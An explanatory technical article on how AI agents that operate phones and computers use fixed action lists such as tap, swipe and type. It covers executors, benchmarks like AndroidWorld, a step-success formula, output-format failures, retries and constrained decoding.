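# Fixed action vocabularies for AI agents that operate phones and computers: effects on reliability and human control

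## How a model operates a phone or computer through a fixed list of actions

An AI agent that operates a phone or computer uses a language model to carry out tasks on the device for its user. The model receives an instruction and a picture of the screen, and ordinary software turns its answers into touches, clicks and keystrokes. *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation*, a 2025 survey, contrasts a chatbot that can recommend coffee beans with a phone agent that can open the app and order a latte.

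Many agents that operate phones and computers may respond only with one action from a short list, called an action vocabulary, such as tap, swipe, type, home or stop. The main alternative is free-form tool use, in which the model writes shell commands or program code, or calls programming interfaces, instead of operating the screen. A short list gives the model fewer ways to write something the software cannot run, but it also breaks a task into many small actions, any of which can go wrong. It limits the agent to things a person could do by hand and watch on the screen, but those include deleting photographs and sending money. It therefore remains to be settled whether the restriction reduces errors and whether it makes the agent easier to control.

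### The loop

The agent works in steps. At the start of each step, the software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's task and, usually, a record of what has happened so far. The model writes one structured action. A separate program, the executor, reads and checks that text, then performs the action on the device.

The model acts on the device only through a separate program. According to Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build such agents on its models, the model replies with a "suggested" function call, which the developer's program has to carry out.

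The executor also has to wait after each action, because a phone needs a moment to open an app or finish an animation, and a screenshot taken too early shows a screen that is about to disappear. In *AndroidLab*, a set of 138 test tasks for phone agents, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the device three seconds after every action. They list the fixed delay as a weakness of their set-up, since response times vary with the model and age of the phone.

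### Five actions and one alarm

Suppose an agent for an Android phone has five actions. Each is a small JSON object, JSON being a common text format made of named fields:

```
{"action": "tap", "x": 540, "y": 1200}
{"action": "swipe", "x1": 540, "y1": 1800, "x2": 540, "y2": 600}
{"action": "type", "text": "clock"}
{"action": "home"}
{"action": "stop", "status": "complete"}
```

*Tap* takes one point on the screen, measured in pixels from the top left corner. *Swipe* takes two points, where the finger lands and where it lifts. *Type* takes text and enters it in whichever field has the cursor. *Home* takes no input and returns the phone to its home screen. *Stop* ends the task with a status of either "complete" or "impossible".

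The user asks for an alarm at 7:00 in the morning while a web page is open. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high, the run might go like this:

| Step | What the screenshot shows | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A web page | `{"action": "home"}` |
| 2 | The home screen, with no clock icon | `{"action": "swipe", "x1": 540, "y1": 1800, "x2": 540, "y2": 600}` |
| 3 | The list of apps, with a search field on top | `{"action": "tap", "x": 540, "y": 220}` |
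| 4 | The search field with a cursor in it | `{"action": "type", "text": "clock"}` |
| 5 | The Clock app among the results | `{"action": "tap", "x": 160, "y": 480}` |
| 6 | The Clock app, open on the stopwatch | `{"action": "tap", "x": 135, "y": 2250}` (the Alarm tab) |
| 7 | The list of alarms | `{"action": "tap", "x": 540, "y": 2000}` (the plus button) |
| 8 | A dial for choosing the hour | `{"action": "tap", "x": 390, "y": 1510}` (the 7) |
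| 9 | A dial for the minutes, already at 00, with AM selected | `{"action": "tap", "x": 800, "y": 1800}` (OK) |
| 10 | The list of alarms, with 7:00 AM switched on | `{"action": "stop", "status": "complete"}` |

The model spends half of these steps just finding the app. In preliminary tests, Xu and colleagues saw agents fail tasks because they could not launch the right app, so the researchers started every task of the main experiment inside it. In the last step, the word "complete" records the model's own judgement of the final screenshot. If the model had misread the dial and set 8:00, it could have ended the run with the same object, and an executor that checks only the format would have accepted it.

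On Android, the executor usually passes each action on through the Android Debug Bridge (adb), a tool that sends commands from a computer to a phone. A tap becomes `input tap 540 1200`. Home becomes a key event with the number 3, as in the sample code of a phone-agent library, Docs.rs' *droidrun-adb 0.1.1*. The executor can use a command line, but the model can only fill in the blanks in five templates.

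An action vocabulary limits the kinds of action an agent can take, but still leaves it many possible actions of each kind. With five action types, an agent using a screen of this size can tap any of 2,592,000 points, make several trillion different swipes, and enter any text with *type*. Finding the right point on the screen (grounding) remains a separate problem.

### Where the list takes effect

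A developer can enforce the list in three places: the prompt, the decoder and the executor.

Most agents describe their actions in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. In *AndroidWorld*, Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024) adapted a web agent to Android and instructed the model to choose from eleven named actions and keep strictly to a given format. Such an instruction makes a valid answer more likely but does not guarantee one, because the model can still write an action that is not on the list, a paragraph of explanation or a tap without coordinates.

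The decoder is the software that picks the model's output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Constrained decoding prevents it from picking any token that would break the required format. For example, if the format allows only five action names, the model cannot write any other.

The executor is the last step, and it checks every action it receives, however the model produced it. OpenAI's published sample executors compare each action with the known types and raise an error if none matches. They also reject a drag with fewer than two points. An executor can also be stricter than the vocabulary. In one practice exercise, OpenAI's agent types a note into a text editor. The tool's *type* action accepts any text, but the executor rejects every input except that note, Select All and Save.

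Only the decoder and the executor enforce the fixed list of actions. A constraint in the decoder prevents the model from producing invalid output, while a check in the executor rejects that output after the model has produced it. The difference affects reliability because a rejection protects the device but leaves the step incomplete, so the agent has to try again or give up. Neither mechanism can detect a well-formed tap on the wrong button.

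The executor can also accidentally undo the restriction if it builds a shell command by pasting the model's text between quotation marks, as in `input text 'clock'`. A quotation mark in the text could close the quotation early, and the phone might run the rest as a command. The *type* action would then allow free-form tool use. OpenAI's desktop sample avoids this by passing the text as a separate argument. For permissions in general, OpenAI advises using instructions to the model in addition to software controls, not in place of them.

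### The same alarm as a command

With free-form tool use, the model could set the alarm in one line. Android apps can request services from one another through messages called intents, and the reference page Android Developers' *AlarmClock* defines one for alarms, with fields for the hour (0 to 23), the minutes (0 to 59) and a request to skip the clock app's own screens:

```
adb shell am start -a android.intent.action.SET_ALARM \
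  --ei android.intent.extra.alarm.HOUR 7 \
  --ei android.intent.extra.alarm.MINUTES 0 \
  --ez android.intent.extra.alarm.SKIP_UI true
```

This one-line command replaces ten steps and uses no coordinates, but it depends on the clock app supporting the intent and on the model getting the long field names right. If the app skips its screens, a person watching the phone may see nothing happen. OpenAI describes a code-execution tool that goes beyond single commands by running scripts with loops and conditions. It warns that one script can perform many actions, so permission checks have to happen inside the environment where the script runs.

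### History: action lists from 2023 to 2025

The five-action list above resembles the ones researchers drew up when language models first began to operate phones. *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents 715,142 recordings of people carrying out instructions on emulated Android phones. Everything those people did is recorded as one of seven action types: a gesture, typing, back, home, enter, task complete and task impossible. A gesture has a start point and an end point, and a tap is a gesture whose two points nearly coincide.

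The last two types, "complete" and "impossible", came from the recordings, where each person had to end the task by pressing a button for one or the other. "Impossible" covered requests such as turning on the flashlight of an emulated phone, or showing starred emails without an internet connection. If the instruction was to turn Wi-Fi off and it was already off, the task counted as complete. Models trained on these recordings therefore had examples of both success and justified refusal.

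Later that year Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AppAgent*, gave GPT-4 six functions: tap, long press, swipe, text, back and exit. They compared this "simplified action space" with a raw interface on 45 tasks in nine apps, allowing ten steps per task. GPT-4 completed 2.2% of the tasks with the raw interface and 48.9% with the simplified one. The experiment does not isolate the effect of a shorter list, because the simplified interface also changed how the model specified locations. The raw interface required screen coordinates, whereas in the simplified one the software numbered every button and field on the screenshot, so the model could write `tap(5)`. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the numbering, having observed that the model struggled to produce accurate coordinates.

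*AndroidLab* built on AppAgent's list. Its overview shows six actions: tap, swipe, type, long press, press key (home or back) and finish. *Finish* can return an answer to the user, which 45 of the 138 tasks need because they ask about what is on the phone. The list has no separate action for ending an impossible task. *GUIOdyssey* (2025), a dataset of tasks that run across several apps, kept separate actions for ending completed and impossible tasks in its list of nine.

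The lists have similar actions for touching and typing but differ in how an agent ends a task. AppAgent's *exit* takes no argument, so an agent calls it the same way whether it has succeeded or given up.

### A current list: OpenAI's computer tool

OpenAI's computer tool, which developers connect to their own browser or desktop, has nine actions: click, double click, scroll, type, wait, keypress, drag, move and screenshot. The model can also hold down keys during mouse actions, such as Ctrl while clicking a link. The tool has no home action because desktops have no equivalent of a phone's home button.

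According to OpenAI's *Computer use*, each reply from the model can now contain an ordered list of actions. The developer's program runs all of them before sending back a screenshot, so one step can cover a click, some typing and a press of Enter. This takes fewer rounds, but the model does not see the screen between those actions, so if the first click lands in the wrong place, the typing does too.

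The list also has no stop action. The loop ends when the model returns no further request to the tool. No status field records why it ended, so a program that needs to distinguish "done" from "impossible" has to read the model's closing text or check the device. The developer can also end the loop. Microsoft's *Computer use* describes a loop of the same design that repeats until the model stops requesting actions "or you decide to stop", and OpenAI tells developers to add limits on steps and time.

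The action list is fixed during a run, but the developer may have chosen it beforehand. In a request to Google's *Computer use* interface, developers can exclude some of the predefined actions or add their own functions. Adding functions gives the agent a list that mixes screen actions and tools.

### AndroidWorld, a common test

To compare these designs, researchers need tasks whose outcomes they can check reliably. A widely used set for phones is AndroidWorld, which Rawles and colleagues at Google published in 2024. It has 116 tasks in 20 apps, including a calendar, a messaging app, an expense tracker and the system settings.

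Each task is a template filled in with new details every time. For example, "Send a text message to this number with this message" gets a new number and message, and a script sets up the phone to match. The phone is an emulated Pixel 6 running Android 13, and its clock starts every task at 15:34 UTC on October 15, 2023. After the run, a rule checks the result. For the text message, it searches the phone's message database for a message with the right number and wording. Where such records are hard to reach, as with the stopwatch, it checks the elements on the screen, and for questions it compares the agent's answer with the correct one. No person or language model has to judge the run, and any route to the right final state counts. The success rate is the share of tasks that pass.

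AndroidWorld's own action vocabulary contains clicks, long presses, scrolling, text entry, home, back and enter, plus an action that opens an app by name. In the alarm example, opening the app by name would replace the first five steps. A *status* action lets the agent report a task as complete or infeasible. Each task has a step limit, typically about twice the number of steps a person needed. The limit is ten steps for entering a timer in the Clock app and 120 for saving a route in a map app.

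In 2024, the best agent scored 30.6%, against 80.0% for two software engineers who had one attempt at each task. These scores are now out of date, but the variation between runs is still relevant. When Rawles and colleagues ran one agent three times with different random details in the tasks, it scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%, so a difference of five points between two agents that each ran once may be luck. In one task, the agent could enter an expense under "Housing", which was visible at once, but consistently failed with "Food", which required a sideways scroll.

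*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) identifies two limitations of AndroidWorld. The benchmark has no automatic way to confirm in advance that every randomly generated version of a task is feasible. It also varies names, numbers and dates, but does not systematically vary the look of the interface or the data already in the apps. An agent's score is good evidence of how it performs on these apps in this condition, but weaker evidence of how it would perform on a phone that someone has used for three years.

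## Which actions the list contains, and what its size costs

Four recent action vocabularies for phone agents contain between six and seventeen actions. *AgentCPM-GUI* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a small model, meant to run on the phone itself, that uses six. The phone makers Xiaomi and vivo describe models with thirteen actions (*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, 2026) and fourteen (*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, 2026), respectively. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines seventeen for a simulated phone that runs in a web browser.

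| | Five-action example | AgentCPM-GUI | Xiaomi-GUI-0 | BlueLM-GUI | MobileGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 5 | 6, which combine | 13 | 14 | 17 |
| Touch | tap, swipe | tap, long press, swipe | tap (once or more), long press, swipe | click, double click, long press, swipe, drag | click, double tap, long press, swipe, drag |
| Text | type | type | type | type | type |
| Keys | home | home, back, enter | home, back | one action for keys such as menu and enter | home, back, recent apps, enter |
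| Shortcuts | none | none | open an app, search | open a suitable app, set a wheel picker, take notes | open an app |
| Waiting | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ending or answering | stop (complete or impossible) | status such as finish or impossible | complete, answer, fail (fourteen types) | terminate (success or failure) | complete, abort, answer |
| Involving the user | no | status "need feedback" | request | clarify, call user | ask a question (not open to general-purpose models) |

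The number of action types depends partly on how developers divide the actions. In AgentCPM-GUI, `{"POINT":[480,320]}` is a tap. Adding `"duration":1000` makes it a one-second long press, adding `"to":"down"` makes it a swipe, and a duration on its own is a wait. Listed separately, AgentCPM-GUI's six types would become eight phone actions and five task-status reports, about as many as Xiaomi's thirteen.

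AgentCPM-GUI mainly shortens the text of each action. It uses JSON without spaces and action names that take few tokens, so an action averages 9.7 tokens. Shorter actions reduce the pause before each tap on a phone, where the model generates text slowly.

Xiaomi's list is most detailed about failure. Its developers merged more than fifty causes of abnormal states they had seen in use into fourteen types that the model can give when it calls *Fail*. They include a missing login, a captcha, a lost network connection, a request for payment authentication and a search without results. The type determines what the surrounding software does next. A missing login requires the user, while after an empty search the agent may only need to go back and try something else. One type, temporary takeover, only pauses the task until the user has finished a step.

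The detail also creates borderline cases, such as a page that asks for an account password, which could fit both "login required" and "password required". Another type, "repeat operation", is for an agent that keeps performing the same action without changing the page. It relies on the model to detect the loop, although the executor could also do this by comparing actions and screenshots.

BlueLM-GUI divides its fourteen actions into four groups: taps and keys, longer gestures, composite actions, and actions that pause, end or hand over the task. The model keeps the text of all its earlier steps but, in training, only the last five screenshots, so it has to use the *take notes* action to record details it will need later, such as a price. The rules forbid it to note credentials or card numbers.

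### What the five-action list leaves out

The five-action list has no *back* action. On many Android phones the agent can still go back by tapping a button at the bottom of the screen or swiping from the edge. Otherwise it has to find a back arrow inside the app. *Home* is a poor substitute, since reopening an app often leads to the screen the agent was trying to leave.

If the list has no *wait* action, an agent looking at a half-loaded page has no harmless choice. It can tap an empty area or swipe, but either may hit something that appears a moment later. A fixed delay in the executor, such as the three seconds in AndroidLab, is long enough for a short animation but not for a slow download.

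A long press requires holding the finger down, which the agent can't do with this list because *swipe* takes two points but no duration. It has to look for the same command in a menu instead, and some apps offer the command only through a long press. The agent can't double tap either, because it takes a screenshot and calls the model between two *tap* actions, and the phone won't treat taps that far apart as one gesture.

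The agent also cannot ask the user questions. If the user wants to message Anna and the phone has two contacts named Anna, the agent can only guess or stop with the status "impossible". *Stop* has no text field, so the agent cannot explain the problem. For the same reason, it cannot answer a question such as "When is my next appointment?", even with the calendar open on the screen.

### Fewer choices or fewer steps

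A shorter list gives the model fewer chances to pick the wrong kind of action. How much this helps depends on how often models make that mistake. *BTL-UI* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested a model with a six-action list on AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks. At each step, the model saw the overall task, the history and a screenshot. The researchers then compared its answer with what the person in the recording had done.

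The larger version of the model, with seven billion parameters, chose the recorded type of action in 88.2% of steps, but matched the complete action, including the place or the text, in only 69.2%. In most of the 30.8% of steps it missed, it chose the right type but got the details wrong. These errors made up 19.0% of all steps.

A longer list of actions can save steps. According to the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, basic touches are easy to learn but lead to longer sequences, more time on the device and more risk, so the model's developers combined common sequences into single actions. *Open*, for example, takes a description of what the user needs, and the phone finds an installed app that fits. With only taps and swipes, the model would have to try apps one by one. *Set scroll widget* sets a wheel picker to a given value in one call, while an agent with only *swipe* might overshoot several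 times.

A simple formula shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, one wrong step ruins the task, and the steps are independent. The chance of completing a task of *n* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(success) = pⁿ

If each step succeeds 98% of the time, a 20-step task succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. If shortcuts reduce it to 12 steps, the probability rises to 0.98¹², or about 0.78. The alarm task described earlier took ten steps, so its probability of success is about 0.82. Opening the clock app by name reduces the task to six steps and raises the probability to about 0.89.

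The same formula gives the price worth paying for a longer list. Suppose extra actions shorten a task from *n* steps to *m* but make each choice harder, so that the accuracy per step falls from *p* to *q*. The two lists are equally good when

q = p^(n/m)

If shortcuts reduce a task from 20 steps to 12 and *p* is 0.98, *q* is about 0.967. The error rate per step could then rise from 2% to about 3.3% before the longer list became the worse choice. If the shortcuts saved only one step in 20, the error rate could rise only to about 2.1%.

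BlueLM-GUI's training also favours short runs. Half of the reward for a whole run depends on how many of the necessary sub-goals the agent reaches, and the other half depends on the number of necessary sub-goals divided by the number of steps. An agent that reaches all five necessary sub-goals gets 0.75 if it takes ten steps and 0.92 if it takes six.

These reasons for composite actions are plausible, but the developers did not measure the effect of including such actions. Their ablation studies, which remove or change one part of a system at a time, vary the training stages, data, context, environment and reward, but not the action list. Comparing finished agents does not isolate the effect either. BlueLM-GUI scores 84.9% on AndroidWorld and Xiaomi-GUI-0 scores 78.9%, but the two differ in their models and training as well as their action lists.

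A composite action also shifts some of the work and risk to ordinary software. If the phone picks the wrong app for "something to edit photos", the model has to detect the error from the next screenshot.

### Why real agents depart from the formula

The formula's assumptions that every error is final and that each step is independent of the others don't hold for an agent that can see the result of its last action.

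An agent that can undo its errors is more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. If it taps the wrong button, it can go back and try again, so the error adds two steps but doesn't make the task fail. Suppose the agent in the 20-step example notices and undoes half of its errors. Only 1% of steps then leave an uncorrected error, and the chance of success rises from 0.67 to about 0.82, ignoring the extra steps.

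Errors also cause further errors. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* points out that one mistaken tap changes the screen the agent sees next and affects all later steps. The agent's training data may hardly cover the resulting situation, because recordings mostly show correct actions on correct screens.

Some agents repeat the same action. *A Task-State Representation for Long-Horizon Mobile GUI Agents* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that kept trying to remove the same bookmark. The screen was slow to update, and the agent took the old image as a sign that the removal had failed.

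When an agent repeats an error, its wrong steps are concentrated in fewer tasks, so more tasks succeed at the same average accuracy per step. If an agent gets 2% of steps wrong across 100 tasks of 20 steps each, it makes 40 wrong steps. If those errors occur independently, about 67 tasks succeed. If the agent makes four wrong steps in a row in each of ten tasks, 90 succeed.

The results that Zheng and colleagues report for Qwen3.5-plus, a general-purpose model, show how loosely length and success go together:

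| Benchmark | Average steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 12.8 | 61.2% |
| MobileWorld (tasks across several apps) | 25.1 | 43.0% |
| VenusBench-Mobile | 38.7 | 15.3% |
| MemGUI-Bench (tasks that rely on memory) | 60.5 | 26.6% |

The AndroidWorld figures correspond to a *p* of about 0.962. With this *p*, the formula predicts 38% for MobileWorld, which is fairly close to the actual result, but only 10% for MemGUI-Bench. The agent did better on MemGUI-Bench than on VenusBench-Mobile, despite taking more steps. The benchmarks differ in difficulty. The step averages also include failed runs, which can continue until they reach the step limit, so a high average is partly a result of failure.

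The researchers then added a second model call after each action. This call compared the screenshots from before and after the action, kept a list of what remained to be done, and reported to the agent whether its last action had worked. The success rate on MobileWorld rose from 43% to 55%, although the average run grew from 25.1 to 27.0 steps. Without the check on the last action, the success rate was 48%.

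On AndroidWorld, the same addition lowered the success rate from 61.2% to 57.8%, a difference of four tasks out of 116. That is within the variation Rawles and colleagues saw between runs of a single agent, so it is weak evidence of harm. The gain on MobileWorld is larger and shows that extra steps can be worthwhile when the agent uses them to check its work.

*Back* and *wait* may be more useful in a short list than their frequency suggests, because agents need them mostly when something has already gone wrong. *Back* lets the agent leave a wrong screen in one step, and *wait* gives it an action to choose while a slow screen loads.

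### An agent with only click and back

In *Okara*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the length of the action list while keeping the model and its input the same. They were looking for Android apps that fail to check the identity of the servers they connect to, so they needed an agent that would open as many screens as possible to make each app contact its servers.

The researchers chose the 100 most downloaded apps in a Chinese app store. A researcher explored each app by hand for 50 steps, which produced a reference set of 567 different windows and 2,341 server connections. The agents also had 50 steps per app. The full list had eight actions: click, long click, type, scroll, drag, back, wait and finish. For the comparison, they restricted Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, to click and back.

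| Measure | Eight actions | Click and back |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the researcher's windows that the agent also reached | 37.0% | 35.5% |
| Share of the agent's windows that the researcher had not reached | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| Share of the researcher's servers that the agent also triggered | 52.7% | 54.2% |
| Share of the agent's servers that the researcher had not triggered | 30.7% | 27.7% |

The restricted agent lost little. It reached nine fewer windows out of 567 in the first row, and did slightly better on the researcher's servers. Yang and colleagues report one figure per set-up and no measure of variation between runs, so differences this small may be chance. Replacing the model had a larger effect. With all eight actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 45.2% of the windows. The researchers kept the full list for their later experiments.

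The result does not carry over easily to agents that work for a user. Okara's agent had no particular goal, and any new screen counted in its favour, so if it could not fill in a form, it could open another menu. An agent that has to send a message can replace typing with clicking only by tapping out the text on the on-screen keyboard, one letter at a time.

The measure is also a poor test of skill. With the same pause between actions, a program that clicked, typed and scrolled at random reached 40.2% of the windows, more than the 32-billion-parameter model reached with either list. An agent can therefore lose most of its actions without a noticeable drop in its score. The experiment supports using a short list to explore apps, but it provides little evidence about completing tasks.

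### One gesture under several names

Action lists also matter during training. Developers often combine several collections of recorded tasks, and each collection comes with its own list.

The same tap can have different coordinates in each. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high, a tap in the centre is (540, 1200) in the five-action example, (500, 500) in AgentCPM-GUI and (0.5, 0.5) in Xiaomi-GUI-0. If a model sends AgentCPM-GUI's numbers to an executor that takes pixel coordinates, this tap lands in the top quarter of the screen.

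The same action name can also mean different things in different lists. Xiaomi's *swipe* both scrolls pages and moves sliders. MobileGym splits these between *swipe*, after which the page keeps gliding, and *drag*, after which it does not. BlueLM-GUI's *type* includes the position of the text field, while Okara's requires the agent to click the field first. A model trained on both conventions may leave out the click when it is required.

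Zhang and colleagues, who developed BTL-UI, cite a finding from OS-Atlas, an earlier model for operating screens, that carelessly mixing data from different sources can significantly harm performance because the action lists conflict. They therefore converted two datasets, GUIOdyssey and AndroidControl, to one list of six actions: back, home, tap, type, swipe and long press. Their prompt also gives the format and purpose of each action. They did not train a second model on the unconverted data, so their results do not show how much the conversion helped.

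Unifying the lists can also remove actions. The six actions in BTL-UI's prompt include neither *wait* nor a stop action. This matters little when researchers only compare single steps with a recording, but an agent on a real phone would need some other way to end a task.

In MobileGym, models that specialise in operating screens keep the action lists they learned in training, and an adapter translates their output into MobileGym's actions. This avoids retraining, but if a model never learned to output *drag*, the adapter cannot add it.

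*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another ambiguity, which a common list does not remove. At many steps several actions would advance the task, but the recording contains only one, and training treats the others as mistakes. Suppose the person in a recording went to the home screen and tapped the clock icon. A model that opens the clock by name gets no credit, even though its solution is better. Each shortcut in a list adds another valid route like this.

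Yang and colleagues conclude that scores on recorded steps are weak predictors of success on live tasks. These scores are also poor estimates of *p* in the formula. BTL-UI matched 69.2% of recorded steps, and using that figure as *p* gives a completion rate of only 2.5% on ten-step tasks. But some of the steps counted as misses were probably valid alternatives, and a live agent could have corrected others.

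### Common actions and rare ones

Models do not handle every action on their list equally well. In *Agent-ScanKit*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with seven to eight billion parameters on AndroidControl. The models were fairly reliable at clicking and typing, though typing had more room for improvement. They did poorly on the home, back, wait and complete actions.

Cheng and colleagues blame the training data, in which examples of finding things on the screen far outnumber the rest. The alarm task shows how such an imbalance arises, since six of its ten steps are taps and *home*, *swipe*, *type* and *stop* occur once each. A smooth run like this one contains no *back* or *wait*, so a model learns little about either from a collection of successful runs. The models tested were small and date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

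Adding an action to the list does not ensure that the agent will use it well. After its first stage of training, BlueLM-GUI could already write both of its actions for involving the user, but it needed a second stage, with examples checked by experts, to learn when to use them. A list with fourteen types of failure, like Xiaomi's, needs examples of each, and some failures are hard to produce on purpose. Many commercial apps do not run on emulated phones, so Xiaomi collects most of its data on real ones, where expired logins and captchas occur naturally.

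An average over all steps can hide a weakness in a rare action. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of getting each of the first nine steps of a ten-step task right, but only an 80% chance of getting the last step, the stop action, right. Its average accuracy per step is still 96%, but its chance of completing the task is 0.98⁹ × 0.80, or about 67%. That is roughly the same as for a 20-step task with 98% accuracy at every step.

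## Forcing the model's output into a valid action

The formula in the previous section counts every step as right or wrong, but some steps produce no action because the executor cannot use what the model wrote. Developers have two main remedies. They can have the executor reject faulty output and ask the model again, or they can use constrained decoding to stop the model from writing it.

### Output that the executor cannot use

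Suppose the right action is `{"action": "tap", "x": 540, "y": 2000}`, the tap on the plus button in the alarm example. The model can miss the format in several ways:

| Error | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Text that the parser cannot read | `Tap the plus button at 540, 2000.` |
| An action that is not on the list | `{"action": "click", "x": 540, "y": 2000}` |
| A missing argument | `{"action": "tap", "x": 540}` |
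| An argument of the wrong type | `{"action": "tap", "x": [540], "y": [2000]}` |
| Several actions at once | a tap, followed by a second tap on the 7 of a dial that is not open yet |

Such errors are common in real software. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source applications that let a language model operate web pages, desktops or phones. In 63% of the applications, the software failed to turn the model's text into an action on its list. One desktop agent failed when the model wrapped its JSON in code-block markers. Another received the action name `functions.click_tool`, which was not on its list. A third crashed on `x=331 y=79` because it expected a comma. After confirming a fault in one application, the researchers looked for it in all the others, so the 63% is the share of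 applications with this weakness, not the share of steps that fail.

A person can tell what each of these outputs means, and a more tolerant parser could accept them. But software that rewrites the model's output can change its meaning. In a quarter of the applications, Shao and colleagues found valid calls that became a different operation before reaching the device. One program replaced a requested scroll of 200 pixels with its own value of 500, and another expanded a short search query into irrelevant text. A parser can safely repair a missing comma because only one reading is possible, but it should not guess a missing coordinate.

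Some formats also require fields that have nothing to do with the action. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) describes a run in which the phone agent AppAgent chose a suitable tap but left out a required summary. The parser rejected the reply and the run ended.

A format check does not catch every wrong label. In 1.6% of the phone-agent failures classified in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), the model worked out the correct answer to the user's question but sent it under an action type such as "wait" or "status" instead of "answer". The automatic check then reported that the answer was missing.

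If an executor expects one action and receives two, it can run only the first, run both, or reject the whole reply. Running only the first is usually safest, because the model then sees a new screenshot before it acts again. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that accepts several actions in one reply but checks them all before running any. If it checked each action just before running it, it would find an error in the third only after the first two had changed the device.

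### Rejecting the output and asking again

Zhao and colleagues measured how much harm invalid output does when the software repeats the request. They gave eight models 55 tasks from OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks with automatic checks, and varied the software around each model in 126 ways. When a reply was invalid, the software sent the same request again without explaining the error. It ended the run with a score of zero after three invalid replies in a row.

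One comparison changed only how the model had to write its actions. In the first format, the model called a single tool and gave a position as two numbers from 0 to 999 in one field. In the second, it called a different function for each action and gave x and y in separate fields, in pixels. Qwen3.8 Flash Next, an open-weight model, scored 81.6 out of 100 with the first format and 28.9 with the second.

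In one task, the model had to insert an audio file into a presentation. With the separate format, it wrote `x=[780], y=[126]`, although the format does not allow square brackets and the prompt contained an example of a correct click. All three attempts were invalid, so the run ended before the first click. With the paired format, the same model completed the task.

Invalid replies ended 20 of the 55 runs with the separate format and two with the paired format. They explain only part of the loss, because 16 runs with the separate format reached the limit of 50 replies, compared with two with the paired format. The two formats differ in their coordinates as well as their syntax.

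Kimi K3, another open-weight model, did far better with the separate format, scoring 87.7 against 32.7 with the paired one. So neither format is easier for models in general, and developers have to test a model with the list they plan to use. Large models can also produce invalid output. Qwen3.5 397B, which has 397 billion parameters, lost 82.75% of its runs to invalid output with the separate format and 18.55% with the paired one, averaged over the other settings.

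Retries work much better when the software explains the error. Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests of Qwen3.8 Flash Next, this time adding the rejected output and an error message to each new request. When the first reply was invalid, the model produced a valid one within three attempts 98.70% of the time. In the audio task, it first put both coordinates into the x field. After an error message about the missing y, it wrote a valid click and went on to complete the task.

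However, 37.93% of the runs with at least one such correction still scored zero. A valid click can land in the wrong place or come at the wrong time. Each retry requires another call to the model, which lengthens the pause before the action.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding begins with a schema, a formal description of the output that the executor accepts. For the five-action list, the schema contains the action names, the fields each action needs and the range of each number. Software turns this schema into an automaton, a set of states that each determine what may come next. For a tap, the automaton passes through states like these:

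| Text so far | What may come next |
|---|---|
| nothing | `{"action": "` |
| `{"action": "` | `tap`, `swipe`, `type`, `home` or `stop` |
| `{"action": "tap` | `", "x": ` |
| `{"action": "tap", "x": ` | a digit |
| `{"action": "tap", "x": 54` | another digit, or `, "y": ` |
| `{"action": "tap", "x": 540, "y": 1200` | `}` |
| `{"action": "tap", "x": 540, "y": 1200}` | the end of the output |

For each position in the output, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The decoder looks up the current state of the automaton and sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero, an operation called masking. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they again add up to one:

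P′(token) = P(token) / Z

Here *P* is the model's original probability for an allowed token, and *Z* is the sum of *P* over all allowed tokens. The decoder picks a token from this new distribution, the automaton moves to its next state, and the process repeats until the action is complete.

Suppose the agent is at the second step of the alarm task, where the right action is to swipe up to the list of apps. The model was trained on data in which agents could open apps by name, so it gives the highest probability to `open_app`, which is not an allowed action. For simplicity, assume that each action name is one token and that *type* and *home* have negligible probabilities.

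| Action | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `open_app` (not on the list) | 0.50 | 0 |
| `tap` | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| `swipe` | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| `stop` | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The allowed actions have a combined probability of 0.50, so each of their probabilities doubles. The output is now always valid, but the decoder has replaced the model's original choice of action. The most likely action is now a tap, although no icon on the screen leads to the clock. The correct swipe and ending the task before it has begun are both twice as likely as before.

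Masking does less damage when the model has chosen a listed action and only made a mistake in writing it. In Zhao and colleagues' audio task, a mask would have blocked the square bracket after `x=` and allowed only digits. The model would probably have written 780 and 126, the position it had already chosen.

Asking the model again without an error message produces the same distribution as masking, but more slowly. In the example, half of all attempts produce `open_app`, and the executor rejects them. Of the attempts it accepts, 60% are taps, 30% swipes and 10% stops. If the decoder always picks the most likely token, the model writes `open_app` every time and retrying doesn't help. An error message can work better than either method because it gives the model new information, such as a list of the available actions, from which the model can work out that it has to swipe.

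A rejected `open_app` also shows that the list lacks an action the model tried to use. Masking hides this evidence unless the software records how much probability the mask removed.

### When an allowed token leads to a forbidden action

Masking can distort the choice further when an action name spans several tokens, because the automaton checks only whether the text so far can still become valid, regardless of how likely the model is to continue it that way.

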